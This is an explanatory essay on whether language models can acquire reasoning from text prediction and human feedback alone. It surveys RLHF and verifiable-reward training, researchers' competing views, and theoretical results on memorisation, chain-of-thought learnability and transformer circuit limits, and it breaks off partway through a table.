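# Can language models learn everything from data and human feedback, without separate reasoning?

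## What the question asks and how language models are trained

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Developers first train it to continue a large amount of human writing, then train it further so that its answers suit the people who use it. OpenAI brought this method to the public with ChatGPT in November 2022. These models now write essays and computer programs and prove theorems, and researchers still disagree about how they do it. *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2023) surveys the early arguments over whether these models understand language, or the physical and social situations it describes.

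A narrower dispute is about what the training has to contain. Some people think that training on enough text, and then on human preferences, gives a model broad competence, including reasoning. Others think that a model trained only this way recalls and recombines its training data, and that reasoning requires something else. People on the two sides often mean different things by "recall" and "something else", so it helps to start with how developers build these models.

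### From text to a base model

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each a number. Pre-training is then a guessing exercise over the whole body of text. The network takes in the opening of a passage and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The passage itself supplies the right answer, so nobody has to label anything. For a passage of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the loss (the number that training reduces) is

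$$L(\phi) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\phi(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $\phi$ stands for the network's weights, its adjustable numbers. If the network gave the real next token a probability of 0.9, that token adds about 0.1 to the sum. At a probability of 0.01 it adds 4.6. After each batch of text an algorithm shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The scale is hard to picture: Nvidia put 25 trillion tokens through Nemotron 3 Nano, a fairly small open model of December 2025, according to a textbook chapter by Nathan Lambert, in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*.

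The loss formula has no term for truth or logic. It weights each token equally, whether the token comes from a sound proof or from a wrong answer copied across many homework sites. The network develops any skill at arithmetic or argument because that skill lowers the loss. The network at the end of this stage is called the base model.

A user gives the model an opening text, called the prompt. One run of the prompt through the network's layers, called a forward pass, produces one token. The software appends that token and runs the network again on the longer text. Because the number of layers is fixed, every token gets the same number of successive computing steps, however hard the question is. Suppose a baker fills 7 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 30 rolls, and the model is asked how many are left. A model that immediately answers "54" must do both the multiplication and the subtraction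 in a single forward pass. If it first writes "7 × 12 = 84, and 84 − 30 = 54", each calculation has its own forward passes, and the later ones can use the written 84.

A chain of thought is text in which a model writes out its reasoning. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports that researchers discovered its value in 2022 as a prompting technique. When they showed a model examples of written-out reasoning, or just told it to "think step by step", it made fewer mistakes on simple logic and arithmetic.

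### From a base model to an assistant

A base model continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions, as an exam paper would, instead of answering it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does much to correct this. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI applied an influential version of RLHF to the base model GPT-3, with the help of about 40 contractors, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

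The contractors began by writing example answers to about 13,000 prompts, which came partly from the contractors themselves and partly from OpenAI's customers. The model then learned to imitate these answers, using the same kind of next-token loss as before but with different text. The result is the supervised model, the starting point for what follows.

Then came comparisons. For each of about 33,000 prompts a contractor ranked between four and nine of the model's answers, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs. From these pairs Ouyang and colleagues fitted a reward model, a second network that takes in a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single score $r_\theta(x, y)$. The fit rests on the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical device for ranking players from the results of their matches. It makes the chance that a person prefers one answer to another depend only on the difference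 between their scores:

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores mean even odds. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of three points 95%. The reward model's loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged first over the $K(K-1)/2$ pairs that a prompt's $K$ answers yield and then over all the prompts. For a single prompt it comes to

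$$\ell_x(\theta) = -\frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{\text{pairs}} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the answer the contractor preferred and $y_l$ is the other answer. The formula depends only on the difference between their scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change the result. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero point, and they set it so that the contractors' own example answers scored 0 on average.

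The last stage needs no new human work. The team took about 31,000 customer prompts with no human answers or rankings attached. The language model writes an answer to each, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. It maximises

$$E\left[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{p_\phi(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, E_{x \sim \text{pre-training text}}\big[\log p_\phi(x)\big]$$

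with the first average running over the model's own answers. The term with $\beta$ is a penalty for drifting from the supervised model, $p_{\text{start}}$. An answer that has become ten times as probable as it was at the start costs $2.3\beta$ of reward. Without the penalty, training can push the model towards strange text that happens to score well, because the reward model is only an approximation and becomes less reliable far from the answers on which it learned. The term with $\gamma$ is the pre-training objective again. Ouyang and colleagues mixed it in because reinforcement learning had lowered the model's scores on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation. (With $\gamma$ at zero the optimum has a simple closed form, in which the starting model's probabilities are reweighted by the exponential of the reward.)

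The reward is therefore a prediction of what a contractor would like. No step independently checks whether an answer is right. The contractors were supposed to weigh truthfulness, but they agreed with each other on only about 73% of comparisons, and the reward model predicted their choices at about the same rate. This hardly matters for a poem, but in a long proof, a fluent answer with a mistake can score higher than a clumsy correct one if the contractor misses the mistake.

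Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check. In Lambert's example, a model has to add up the primes below 20, and a short script extracts the final number from the response and returns a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the script runs unit tests. Training samples many answers, adjusts the weights to make the correct ones more likely and repeats, sometimes for hundreds of passes over the same questions. The first well-known successes were OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. Models like these, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, are called reasoning models. They are built on ordinary base models, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explained in a *Science* column excerpted in New Savanna's *What's going on inside so-called "reasoning model" LLMs* (2025); for R1 it was DeepSeek's V3. Reasoning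 models still go through a great deal of RLHF, and Lambert, in *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, describes the clean distinction between the two methods as "pedagogical, but in practice rare". Nvidia used both on Nemotron 3 Nano. A reasoning model's success is therefore poor evidence about what RLHF could have done alone, and what RLVR adds is disputed.

### What "separate reasoning" can mean

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2023), in *Math is hard*, used the product of 47,323 and 19,223, which is 909,690,029, to argue against the claim that language models can multiply. A model trained only with pre-training and RLHF will very likely get some digits wrong if it has to reply at once, and a close answer is still wrong. If it may write out the long multiplication, it has a fair chance of being right. With a calculator, it will be right as long as it copies the numbers properly. Whether this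 model "needs separate reasoning" depends on which of these aids counts as separate, and on whether training could have removed the weakness.

The most literal meaning of "separate reasoning" is an outside program, such as a calculator, a planner or a proof checker. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus argue for systems that join neural networks to symbolic reasoning, and against the idea that scaling is enough. Subbarao Kambhampati, who works on planning algorithms at Arizona State University, describes a specific design he calls LLM-Modulo in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024). The language model proposes a plan, and a verifier with an explicit model of the task tests it and sends back criticism until a plan passes. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus works in a related way with Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

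Models now often succeed without any such program. In May 2026, an OpenAI reasoning model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane. When Quanta Magazine asked Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI whether a tool like Lean had played a part, he found the question odd: "when humans reason, we don't use Lean." A model can therefore find a hard answer without an outside program, but Kambhampati's point about certifying answers still holds, because a sound verifier gives a guarantee that a well-trained guesser cannot. Mathematicians certified the Erdős result, extracting the argument from the model's long output and rewriting it as a conventional proof.

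"Separate reasoning" can also mean an extra training stage that rewards correct answers, which in practice means RLVR. Chain-of-thought prompting worked in 2022, two years before o1, so some competence at multi-step problems does not depend on this stage. It is harder to say how much does, partly because a model can skip the stage and still learn from the output of a model that went through it. OpenThinker3-7B, a small open model that Lambert describes, reached strong results on reasoning tests through imitation alone, but its 1.2 million training examples were worked solutions written by another reasoning model, QwQ-32B. Formally, this counts as learning from data, since nobody rewarded OpenThinker3-7B for correct answers. A purist would want to exclude it because the data carried the results of a reasoning model's training.

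The last candidate for separate reasoning is the working a model writes before its answer. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in March 2023 that models were bad at multi-step reasoning in their heads but "quite good" when they could think out loud. On his account, text and RLHF are enough if the model writes out its working, but fall short if it doesn't. Calling the working separate is a little strained, because the same network writes it with the same weights, having learned how from text in which people show their steps. Someone who thinks data and feedback are enough can fairly claim it as a product of both. It looks like an external aid only when the question is what the network can do in one forward pass.

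The Erdős result has different implications for each of these meanings. It is evidence against the need for an outside program. It leaves open whether text and RLHF would have been enough, since the model was a reasoning model and had additional training. It provides no evidence about answers given without written working.

### From recall to new combinations

"Recall" needs defining too. In *Can Large Language Models Reason?*, Mitchell contrasts abstract reasoning with memorising the training data and later matching new problems to patterns in it. François Chollet, who created the Keras programming library, instead separates fetching a stored "program template" for a known kind of task from adapting to something new, according to the forum post *François Chollet on the limitations of LLMs in reasoning*. Both contrasts group several abilities into just two categories, so a scale with five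 steps is more useful. The baker's problem can fall on any step, depending on what the training text contained and what the network does with it.

1. Verbatim recall. The training text contained this very problem, and the model reproduces its answer, 54. Change the 30 to 31 and it may still reply 54.
2. A filled-in template. The text contained hundreds of problems in which somebody fills containers and sells part of the contents. The model has the pattern "first number times second, minus third" and inserts 7, 12 and 30. New numbers do no harm, but a twist does. If 5 of the rolls sold were left over from yesterday, 59 of today's remain, and the template still gives 54.
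3. Approximate retrieval. The model blends pieces of many similar solutions, token by token. It will often cope with yesterday's rolls, because other problems contain twists like that one. Its errors become more frequent as the wording or the numbers become rarer, even where the logic stays the same.
4. A learned rule. The network has acquired a procedure for multiplying that works whatever the numbers are. Then 7,318 trays of 4,926 rolls are no harder in principle than 7 trays of 12, given room to carry out the steps.
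5. A new combination of rules. The baker now lays out the remaining 54 rolls in the largest possible square and wants to know how many do not fit. The square takes 49, so the answer is 5. If the training text taught multiplication, subtraction and squares but never joined them in this way, the model has to do the joining.

Someone who sees only the reply "54" cannot tell which of these steps produced it, and the same model can recite one answer and compute the next. Memorisation means success that depends on having seen the item or a close match. It includes verbatim recall and some uses of templates. Generalisation has a clear meaning only relative to a stated difference between training and test. The template, for example, generalises to new numbers but not to new twists. Contamination is the presence of test questions in the training data. It matters because verbatim recall can then be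 mistaken for any of the other steps.

The same difficulty arises with people. Kambhampati gives the example of asking job candidates why manhole covers are round. Interviewers may have learned something about analytical skill from the question at first, but now they mostly learn whether the candidate has studied lists of interview questions. He suggests changing a problem's surface details while keeping its logic. His group gave GPT-4 planning problems from Blocks World, a toy domain about stacking blocks, and it solved about 30%. When they disguised the names of the objects and actions, its performance collapsed, while standard planning programs still solved the problems easily. Approximate retrieval would produce this pattern, and GPT-4 in 2023 was probably doing little more than that on this task. We would have to rerun the test to know whether the result holds for the models of 2026.

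Mitchell has since said, in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), that it is hard to know what "transfer" to a new area would mean for a model trained on more or less all published mathematics. She was willing to call it creative when a model joins two ideas that nobody expected to fit together. But outsiders do not know what the training data contained, so they can rarely show that a combination is new.

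### Who holds what, and what each view predicts

Sutskever summarized the first view in the 2023 interview when he said that "predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" behind it. The baker's problem shows why someone might believe this. A network trained on a million such problems can lower its loss a little by storing common answers, but it can lower it much further by learning to multiply, which also takes less space than a table of every product. Sutskever argued that predicting what people write similarly pushes a model to learn about the thoughts and feelings that shape their writing. He also denied that imitation limits a model to human level, since one could ask it what a person of great insight would do, even if no such person exists. When Patel asked where that insight would come from, Sutskever replied that the model would extrapolate from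 the data of regular people.

Loss falls along a regular curve as developers add data, parameters and computing power, so according to the scaling hypothesis, enough of each should bring understanding. The weak point is the word "well", because a network can have a very low average loss and still be bad at long multiplication, which makes up a tiny share of human writing. Sutskever later grew more doubtful. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and that he did not think a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He compared them to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and knows every technique, but will probably have a less distinguished career than a talented classmate who practised for 100.

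Kambhampati argues that language models are good at "a form of universal approximate retrieval". Unlike a database, which returns exactly what somebody stored in it, a language model rebuilds a plausible continuation piece by piece, so there is no guarantee that it will recite a text correctly. Kambhampati attributes both its inventiveness and its fabrications to this inexact retrieval. In his view, fine-tuning a model on solved planning problems only turns planning into another memory task. In his laboratory's experiments, asking models to criticise their own plans made results worse, because the models rejected good solutions as well as accepting bad ones.

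He has extended the hypothesis to reasoning models. He told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that what they do is "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, though closer to pattern matching. In his view, the chain of thought adds text to the model's input that makes a good continuation more likely, much as a person mumbles half-relevant words to jog their memory. He suggests that training works so well in mathematics and programming because automatic checks show which pieced-together solutions are correct. He presents this as a working hypothesis.

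Marcus draws a similar conclusion from an experiment in which researchers trained a network of 2 billion parameters on 50 million arithmetic records. It got 85% of five-digit multiplications right, against about 5% for ChatGPT, but its accuracy fell as the numbers grew longer. Marcus argued that a system that had learned the rule would not decline like that, and that the network was "generalizing by similarity" and had never arrived at an algorithm for multiplication. The decline is evidence about that network, but one experiment is not enough to support the same claim about language models in general. Marcus still holds this view. In April 2026, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he declared that a 2025 paper from Apple had been vindicated. That paper had found that reasoning models solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with a few discs and fail completely with more.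 Bubeck says Apple's results are wrong and attributes them to a quirk of training in models now obsolete. He says that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading figures in reinforcement learning, accept that imitating people reproduces many human abilities to a competent level, but doubt that it can go beyond them. They argue that useful human data is running out in mathematics, programming and science, and that a new theorem is by definition not in that data. They think human feedback is also limited, since "the agent cannot discover better strategies that are underappreciated by the human rater". They propose rewarding models for the consequences of their actions. People can still report those consequences, for example by eating a cake and saying how it tasted, but a rater who judges the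 recipe on paper is prejudging the result. Their strongest example is AlphaProof, which started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker, and won a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Mitchell and Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, stand between the camps. Mitchell accepts that reasoning models are more accurate than their predecessors, but adds that the chain of thought need not reflect what goes on inside the network, and that one can often delete much of it. She wants models to reach the right answer "for the right reason", because only then can people trust answers that nobody can check. Linzen cares whether a system can "apply an algorithm reliably, regardless of whether you call [it] reasoning or not".

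These views lead to different expectations about RLHF. Silver and Sutton discuss its limits directly, while the others' expectations follow from their views on prediction or on further training in general.

| Holder | New problems | RLHF alone | Answers without working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever in 2023; the scaling hypothesis | Success spreads as base models improve, eventually past the human authors of the data | Enough to bring out what prediction has already taught | Weak on problems with many steps, improving with scale and training |
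| Kambhampati; Marcus | Success falls with distance from the training text, even where the logic is unchanged | Changes which text the model retrieves, and gives it no reliable algorithm | Less accurate, since the model has fewer cues for retrieval |
| Silver and Sutton | Competent on human ground, rarely beyond it until rewards come from consequences | Stops at what human raters can recognise as good | No definite prediction, though human language is unlikely to be the best medium for thought |
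| Mitchell; Linzen | Real successes beside failures on small variations, so each ability needs its own test | No general prediction; reliability has to be measured | Less accurate, though cutting part of the working may cost little |

Even a spectacular success helps less than one might hope in choosing among these views. Kambhampati responded to the Erdős result by saying that "we are in wondrous times". Marcus, in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, called it "clearly impressive" and asked how many attempts had failed: "we have a numerator but not a denominator." Silver and Sutton can attribute the result to rewards for correct answers, while someone who believes in scale can attribute it to a better base model.

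Failures are more useful for telling retrieval from a learned rule. If accuracy drops when an experimenter renames the objects in a problem, or lengthens a sum while leaving enough room for the working, retrieval explains the result better than a learned rule does. If accuracy holds, defenders of retrieval can either concede the point for that task or stretch "approximate retrieval" to cover any recombination, including the baker's square. The stretched hypothesis would rule nothing out. Kambhampati tests a version that could prove false, because it predicts that disguising the names should hurt accuracy and that the wording of the chain of thought should matter little.

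## What theory says can be learned, computed and reinforced

Part of this dispute is mathematical. Researchers have proved results about what a learner can learn from a given kind of data, which calculations fit into one forward pass, and how RLHF changes a model's answers if training reaches its optimum. These results rule out some strong claims on both sides. However, the proofs concern idealised models, and several rest on unproved conjectures, so we cannot use them to determine how a particular commercial model arrived at a particular answer.

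### Why data alone does not pick the rule

Suppose a network has trained on every product of two numbers below 1,000 and gets them all right. It may have learned to multiply, or it may have learned a rule that multiplies numbers below 1,000 and returns 0 otherwise. Both rules fit the data perfectly, as do infinitely many others, so which one the network learns depends on its architecture, starting weights and training algorithm, which make some rules easier to learn than others. Researchers call this inductive bias. Sutskever's view that good prediction leads to understanding rests partly on the assumption that this bias favours general procedures.

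Guarantees about learning therefore start by limiting the candidates. Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, use one of the simplest. Suppose the true rule is one of $|F|$ candidates, and the learner returns any candidate that agrees with all its examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its answer is wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new cases, provided the number of examples is at least

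$$m = \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\log |F| + \log \frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

A learner choosing among a million candidates needs about 3,700 examples to reach 1% error with 99% confidence. With a million times as many candidates, it would need only about 2,800 more examples, so a very flexible learner can still learn from a finite amount of text.

The theorem's guarantee covers only new cases that come from the same source as the training examples. If that source never produces a number above 999, a learner can return 0 for 1,000 × 1,000 and still fully satisfy the guarantee. The arithmetic network that Marcus discussed got worse on longer numbers, which the theorem doesn't cover.

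### Why an accurate learner has to memorise

Some answers follow no rule at all. Knowing the capitals of a hundred countries does not help anyone work out the capital of Burkina Faso. Vitaly Feldman, then at Google, turned this observation into a theorem about classification, the task of assigning a label to each item. Part of the work in Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, was to define memorisation so that one can measure it. Train an algorithm $A$ on a dataset $S$, then train it again with example $i$ left out, and compare how often the resulting models give that example its recorded label:

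$$\text{mem}(A,S,i) = \Pr_{h \sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i] - \Pr_{h \sim A(S \setminus i)}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

If the model gives the label 95% of the time when trained with the example and 10% of the time when trained without it, the score is 0.85. Feldman suggests counting a label as memorised when its score is above a fixed value such as 0.5.

The training data for a program that names birds in photographs contain many kinds of case, such as a robin on a lawn or a heron flying at dusk. A few kinds are common and thousands are rare, a pattern called a long tail. In a dataset of $n$ photographs, many kinds appear exactly once. Some of these have a true frequency of around $1/n$ and will probably come up again, while others are outliers that will almost never recur. Memorising a photograph of an uncommon kind lowers the error rate by about $1/n$, but memorising an outlier barely lowers it. The learner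 can't tell them apart from one example of each, so its best policy is to memorise both.

The theorem puts a price on refusing. A learner's expected error is at least the lowest achievable error plus $\tau_1$ times the number of once-seen examples that it still gets wrong, where

$$\tau_1 = \frac{E[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{E[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}$$

and $\alpha$ is the frequency of a kind. This looks worse than it is. The factor $\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$ is proportional to the chance that a kind with frequency $\alpha$ appears exactly once, so $\tau_1$ is the frequency one should expect of a kind that has appeared exactly once. Feldman works out an example with 50,000 kinds and 50,000 samples, in which the $i$-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to $1/i$ (a Zipf distribution, which word frequencies roughly follow). Each example that the learner fails to fit costs about $0.47/n$.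 About 17% of the samples appear only once, and a learner that does not fit them ends up about 7 percentage points worse than it could be, on a problem where the best possible error is about 15%.

Some evidence suggests that real training behaves like this. Differentially private training limits how much any single example can influence the model, which prevents it from memorising individual labels. Feldman cites a model that read 92.8% of house numbers correctly with normal training but only 82.7% with private training. Private training can harm a model in other ways, so that comparison is only suggestive. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later tested the idea more directly by removing the memorised examples from image datasets, and accuracy fell significantly. They also found individual training pictures whose removal made the model fail on one particular similar test picture.

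*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, points out that it is less clear how far the result extends beyond such cases. The theorem assumes that for many items the learner cannot predict the label without having seen it, which describes birthplaces and irregular verbs well but multiplication poorly. So reciting obscure facts is little evidence of whether a language model can reason, because the best possible learner would recite them too. Memorisation and reasoning may even help each other. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) builds on Feldman's result and argues that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of them.

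Feldman's argument also applies to problems that have a simple rule, if the rule is too hard to find. How hard it is to find depends heavily on what the data contain.

### What changes when the data include the working

Parity is the standard example of a rule that is easy to state but hard to learn from examples. Someone secretly picks some of the positions in a string of $n$ bits, and the answer is 1 if those positions contain an odd number of ones. Training by small corrections, which is how neural networks learn, takes on the order of $2^n$ steps to find the rule from strings and answers alone. For 50 bits, that is about a million billion steps. Training can't build on partial progress, because a guess with 49 positions right and one wrong does no better than a coin toss.

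Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, showed that the difficulty disappears when the training text includes the intermediate steps. He used a linear predictor, about the simplest there is. It adds up a weighted score for each possible next token and writes the one with the highest score. In one step such a predictor cannot even compute the parity of two bits, $a$ and $b$. But it can if it writes three tokens instead of one:

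1. Write 1 if $a + b \ge 1$, otherwise 0. (At least one of the bits is 1.)
2. Write 1 if $a + b \ge 2$, otherwise 0. (Both are.)
3. Subtract the second token from the first, and write 1 if the result is at least 1. (Exactly one is.)

A linear predictor can compare a weighted sum with a threshold. Any computer program can be rewritten as a circuit of such comparisons, and the circuit's size grows only polynomially with the program's running time. The predictor then writes the result of one comparison per token.

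It can also learn to do this efficiently, because the training text supplies the correct value of every intermediate token, which splits a calculation of $T$ steps into $T$ easy prediction problems. Malach proved that for any function a computer can calculate in time $T(n)$, there is a dataset of texts, each of length polynomial in $T(n)$, such that training a linear next-token predictor on it efficiently produces a good approximation of the function.

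The guarantee depends on the condition "there exists a dataset." To write the texts in that dataset, somebody must already be able to run the algorithm and record its steps. Without that record, the guarantee fails, because under standard cryptographic assumptions no method can efficiently learn every efficiently computable function from inputs and outputs alone. Malach acknowledges this and proposes treating the number of written steps a problem needs, which he calls length complexity, as a separate measure of difficulty. One can sometimes reduce length complexity by making the problem harder in other ways. For example, a predictor that can handle the parity of $k$ bits at once needs only about $n/k$ written steps to compute the parity of $n$ bits, but each step becomes exponentially harder to learn as $k$ grows.

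He also tried it on four-digit multiplication, using a small network with no attention mechanism (the component that lets a language model look back at chosen parts of its input). The network trained on three quarters of all pairs of four-digit numbers, with the long multiplication written out digit by digit. It got 96.9% of the unseen pairs exactly right, compared with about 5% for GPT-4 at the time. This shows that writing out the steps helps a great deal, and that the network learned well beyond verbatim recall. The test pairs were also four-digit numbers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the network could multiply five-digit numbers.

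Malach's theorem is unrealistic in one respect, because its predictor may use different weights for every position in the text, whereas a language model uses the same weights for each token it writes. Joshi and colleagues analysed the realistic version. They measured how flexible the next-token rule is by its VC dimension $D$, the largest number of inputs for which the available rules can produce every possible combination of answers. If the data include the working, the number of examples needed grows at most like $D \log T$, where $T$ is the number of steps. If the data include only questions and final answers, it can grow like $D \cdot T$. For a calculation of a thousand steps, $D$ is multiplied by about 7 in the first case and by 1,000 in the second. For some kinds of rule, the final answers contain nearly as much information as the working, but finding a rule that fits them may still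 take an impossible amount of computing. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) has a similar result for learners that see one case at a time. If they see only the final token, their mistakes can increase with the length of the chain. For a broad class of rules, seeing the whole chain prevents this.

This partly supports the view that text is enough. Human writing is full of worked sums, proofs and commented code, and the theory gives no reason to expect a limit on learning procedures like these. It offers much less support where people publish results without showing how they got them.

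### What fits into one forward pass

The linear predictor needed three tokens to solve a problem that a larger network could solve in one. How much can a full-sized language model compute before it writes anything?

Almost all language models are transformers. In each layer of a transformer, attention gives every position in the text a weighted average of information from other positions, and the layer then processes each position separately. All positions are processed at the same time, but the layers run one after another. A longer prompt therefore adds more parallel computation but no more sequential steps.

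Complexity theorists describe computations of this shape as circuits, which are networks of logic gates without loops. The depth of a circuit is the length of its longest path from input to output. The class TC0 contains the problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays constant and whose number of gates grows only polynomially as the input gets longer, where some gates may take a majority vote over any number of inputs. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer computes nothing outside TC0 in one forward pass, provided that its internal numbers have only about $\log n$ digits for an input of $n$ tokens. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, sketch how such proofs work. The proofs replace each operation in a layer with a small circuit. Averaging $n$ numbers is the most demanding operation and requires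 majority gates. Because the number of layers is fixed, the stacked circuits also have a fixed total depth.

The proof holds for any weights, so training cannot remove the bound. It applies equally to a base model, a model after RLHF and a reasoning model that must answer immediately.

Most theorists believe that some problems lie outside TC0. One is working out the final order of five cups after a long list of instructions for rearranging them, which seems to require following the list from start to finish. Others are finding out whether a route exists between two points in a large network and solving systems of linear equations. But as Kolaitis and Sengupta note, nobody has proved that TC0 is smaller than the class of all problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. If the two classes were equal, TC0 would include all three of these problems.

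Multiplication of two whole numbers and parity are both in TC0. So when a model that has to reply immediately gets some digits of 47,323 × 19,223 wrong, the TC0 bound does not explain the error. Either the network is too shallow or too narrow for numbers of that size, or it never learned a good method.

### What written steps add

Written working helps with the cups just as it did with the baker's rolls: the model writes down the new order after each instruction, and then has only one more instruction to apply. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this helps for an input of length $n$:

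- With about $\log n$ written steps, a transformer gains little or nothing.
- With about $n$ steps, it can simulate any machine that reads its input once and has a fixed number of internal states. This covers the cups.
- With a number of steps polynomial in $n$, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

The last of these requires the transformer to imitate a computer's memory. It writes down each change to the memory and, to read a cell, looks back for the most recent change to that cell. The construction uses a slightly idealised kind of attention, and a polynomial number of steps can be a very large number of tokens. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, under the stricter assumption that the precision of the network's numbers does not grow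 with the input. In their version, $T$ written steps are enough to compute anything that a circuit with $T$ gates can.

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on four tasks. One was adding numbers and keeping only the remainder, which is easy to do in parallel, and even very shallow networks could do it without written steps. On the other three tasks, which included combining permutations and repeated squaring, networks without written steps needed many layers or failed, while networks with written steps needed only a few layers.

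These results bear on two of the meanings of "separate reasoning". If the usual conjectures hold, they are strong evidence that a model needs written working to solve long serial problems. They also weaken the case for needing an outside program, since in principle the model can carry out the program's steps itself. Planning, Kambhampati's subject, does not change this. Assuming a standard conjecture, even polynomially many written steps would not be enough for planning in its most general form, but the worst cases would defeat a conventional planner too. However, a transformer that could in principle execute an algorithm may never have learned to, and Merrill and Sabharwal say explicitly that their constructions do not show that it would learn to.

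### Problems of ordinary size

A circuit bound describes what happens as inputs grow without limit. The baker's problem has two steps and a model may have 80 layers, so the TC0 result doesn't rule out an immediate correct answer.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, found that a model with a fixed number of layers can handle surprisingly long lists of instructions. One layer or group of layers combines neighbouring instructions into pairs, the next combines the pairs into fours, and so on, so a thousand instructions take ten rounds instead of a thousand steps in order. Their construction uses roughly $4\log_2 n + 5$ layers for the cups and similar problems, so four more layers double the number of instructions it can handle. By their estimate, 32 layers are enough for 107 instructions and 80 layers for about 440,000.

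For routes in a network, the corresponding figures are 128 points and 2.1 billion points. I would not take the second figure as a practical forecast, because the construction needs $n^3$ blank tokens as working space for $n$ points. That is about two million tokens for 128 points and about $10^{28}$ for 2.1 billion.

Trained models roughly matched the prediction for permutations. Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers with between 6 and 24 layers on 100 million sequences of permutations, and measured how far along a sequence each network stayed at least 95% accurate. Each doubling of that length took about 4.8 extra layers. Their fitted line gives a length of about 23 permutations for 6 layers and about 310 for 24. Widening the layers helped far less, adding only about seven permutations per doubling.

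The training data in this experiment included the correct running result at every position. This is close to including the intermediate steps, so the networks had a much easier task than a network that sees only final answers. The experiment shows that gradient training can find the pairing trick under good conditions, but not whether a language model would learn it from ordinary text. A model with more than enough layers for twenty cups could still fail because it hadn't learned the trick well.

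### What RLHF does at its optimum

RLHF cannot add layers, but it can change which answers a model gives, and there is an exact formula for the change. Take the RLHF objective from the previous section without the term that mixes in pre-training text, and consider a single prompt. Write $p_0(y)$ for the probability of answer $y$ before reinforcement learning, $p(y)$ for its probability afterwards and $r(y)$ for its reward. Training tries to maximise

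$$J(p) = \sum_y p(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}\right]$$

Now define a new set of probabilities by multiplying each old one by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and dividing by whatever number $Z$ makes them add up to 1:

$$p^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y) = \beta\log\frac{p^*(y)}{p_0(y)} + \beta\log Z$. Put this into the objective, and $p_0$ cancels:

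$$J(p) = \beta\log Z - \beta\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p^*(y)}$$

The first term does not depend on $p$. The sum in the second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far $p$ is from $p^*$. It is never negative and is zero only when $p = p^*$, so the best possible $p$ is $p^*$. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), Korbak and colleagues interpret this as an update of beliefs, in which the starting model is the prior and the reward serves as new evidence.

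Suppose there are only two possible answers, one right and one wrong, and the right one scores $\Delta$ more. Dividing one probability by the other removes $Z$:

$$\frac{p^*(\text{right})}{p^*(\text{wrong})} = \frac{p_0(\text{right})}{p_0(\text{wrong})}\cdot e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

A model that gives the right answer 0.1% of the time starts with odds of 1 to 999. To reach 50%, it needs $e^{\Delta/\beta} = 999$, so $\Delta/\beta$ has to be about 6.9.

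| Right answer before training | $\Delta/\beta$ needed for 50% | $\Delta/\beta$ needed for 99% |
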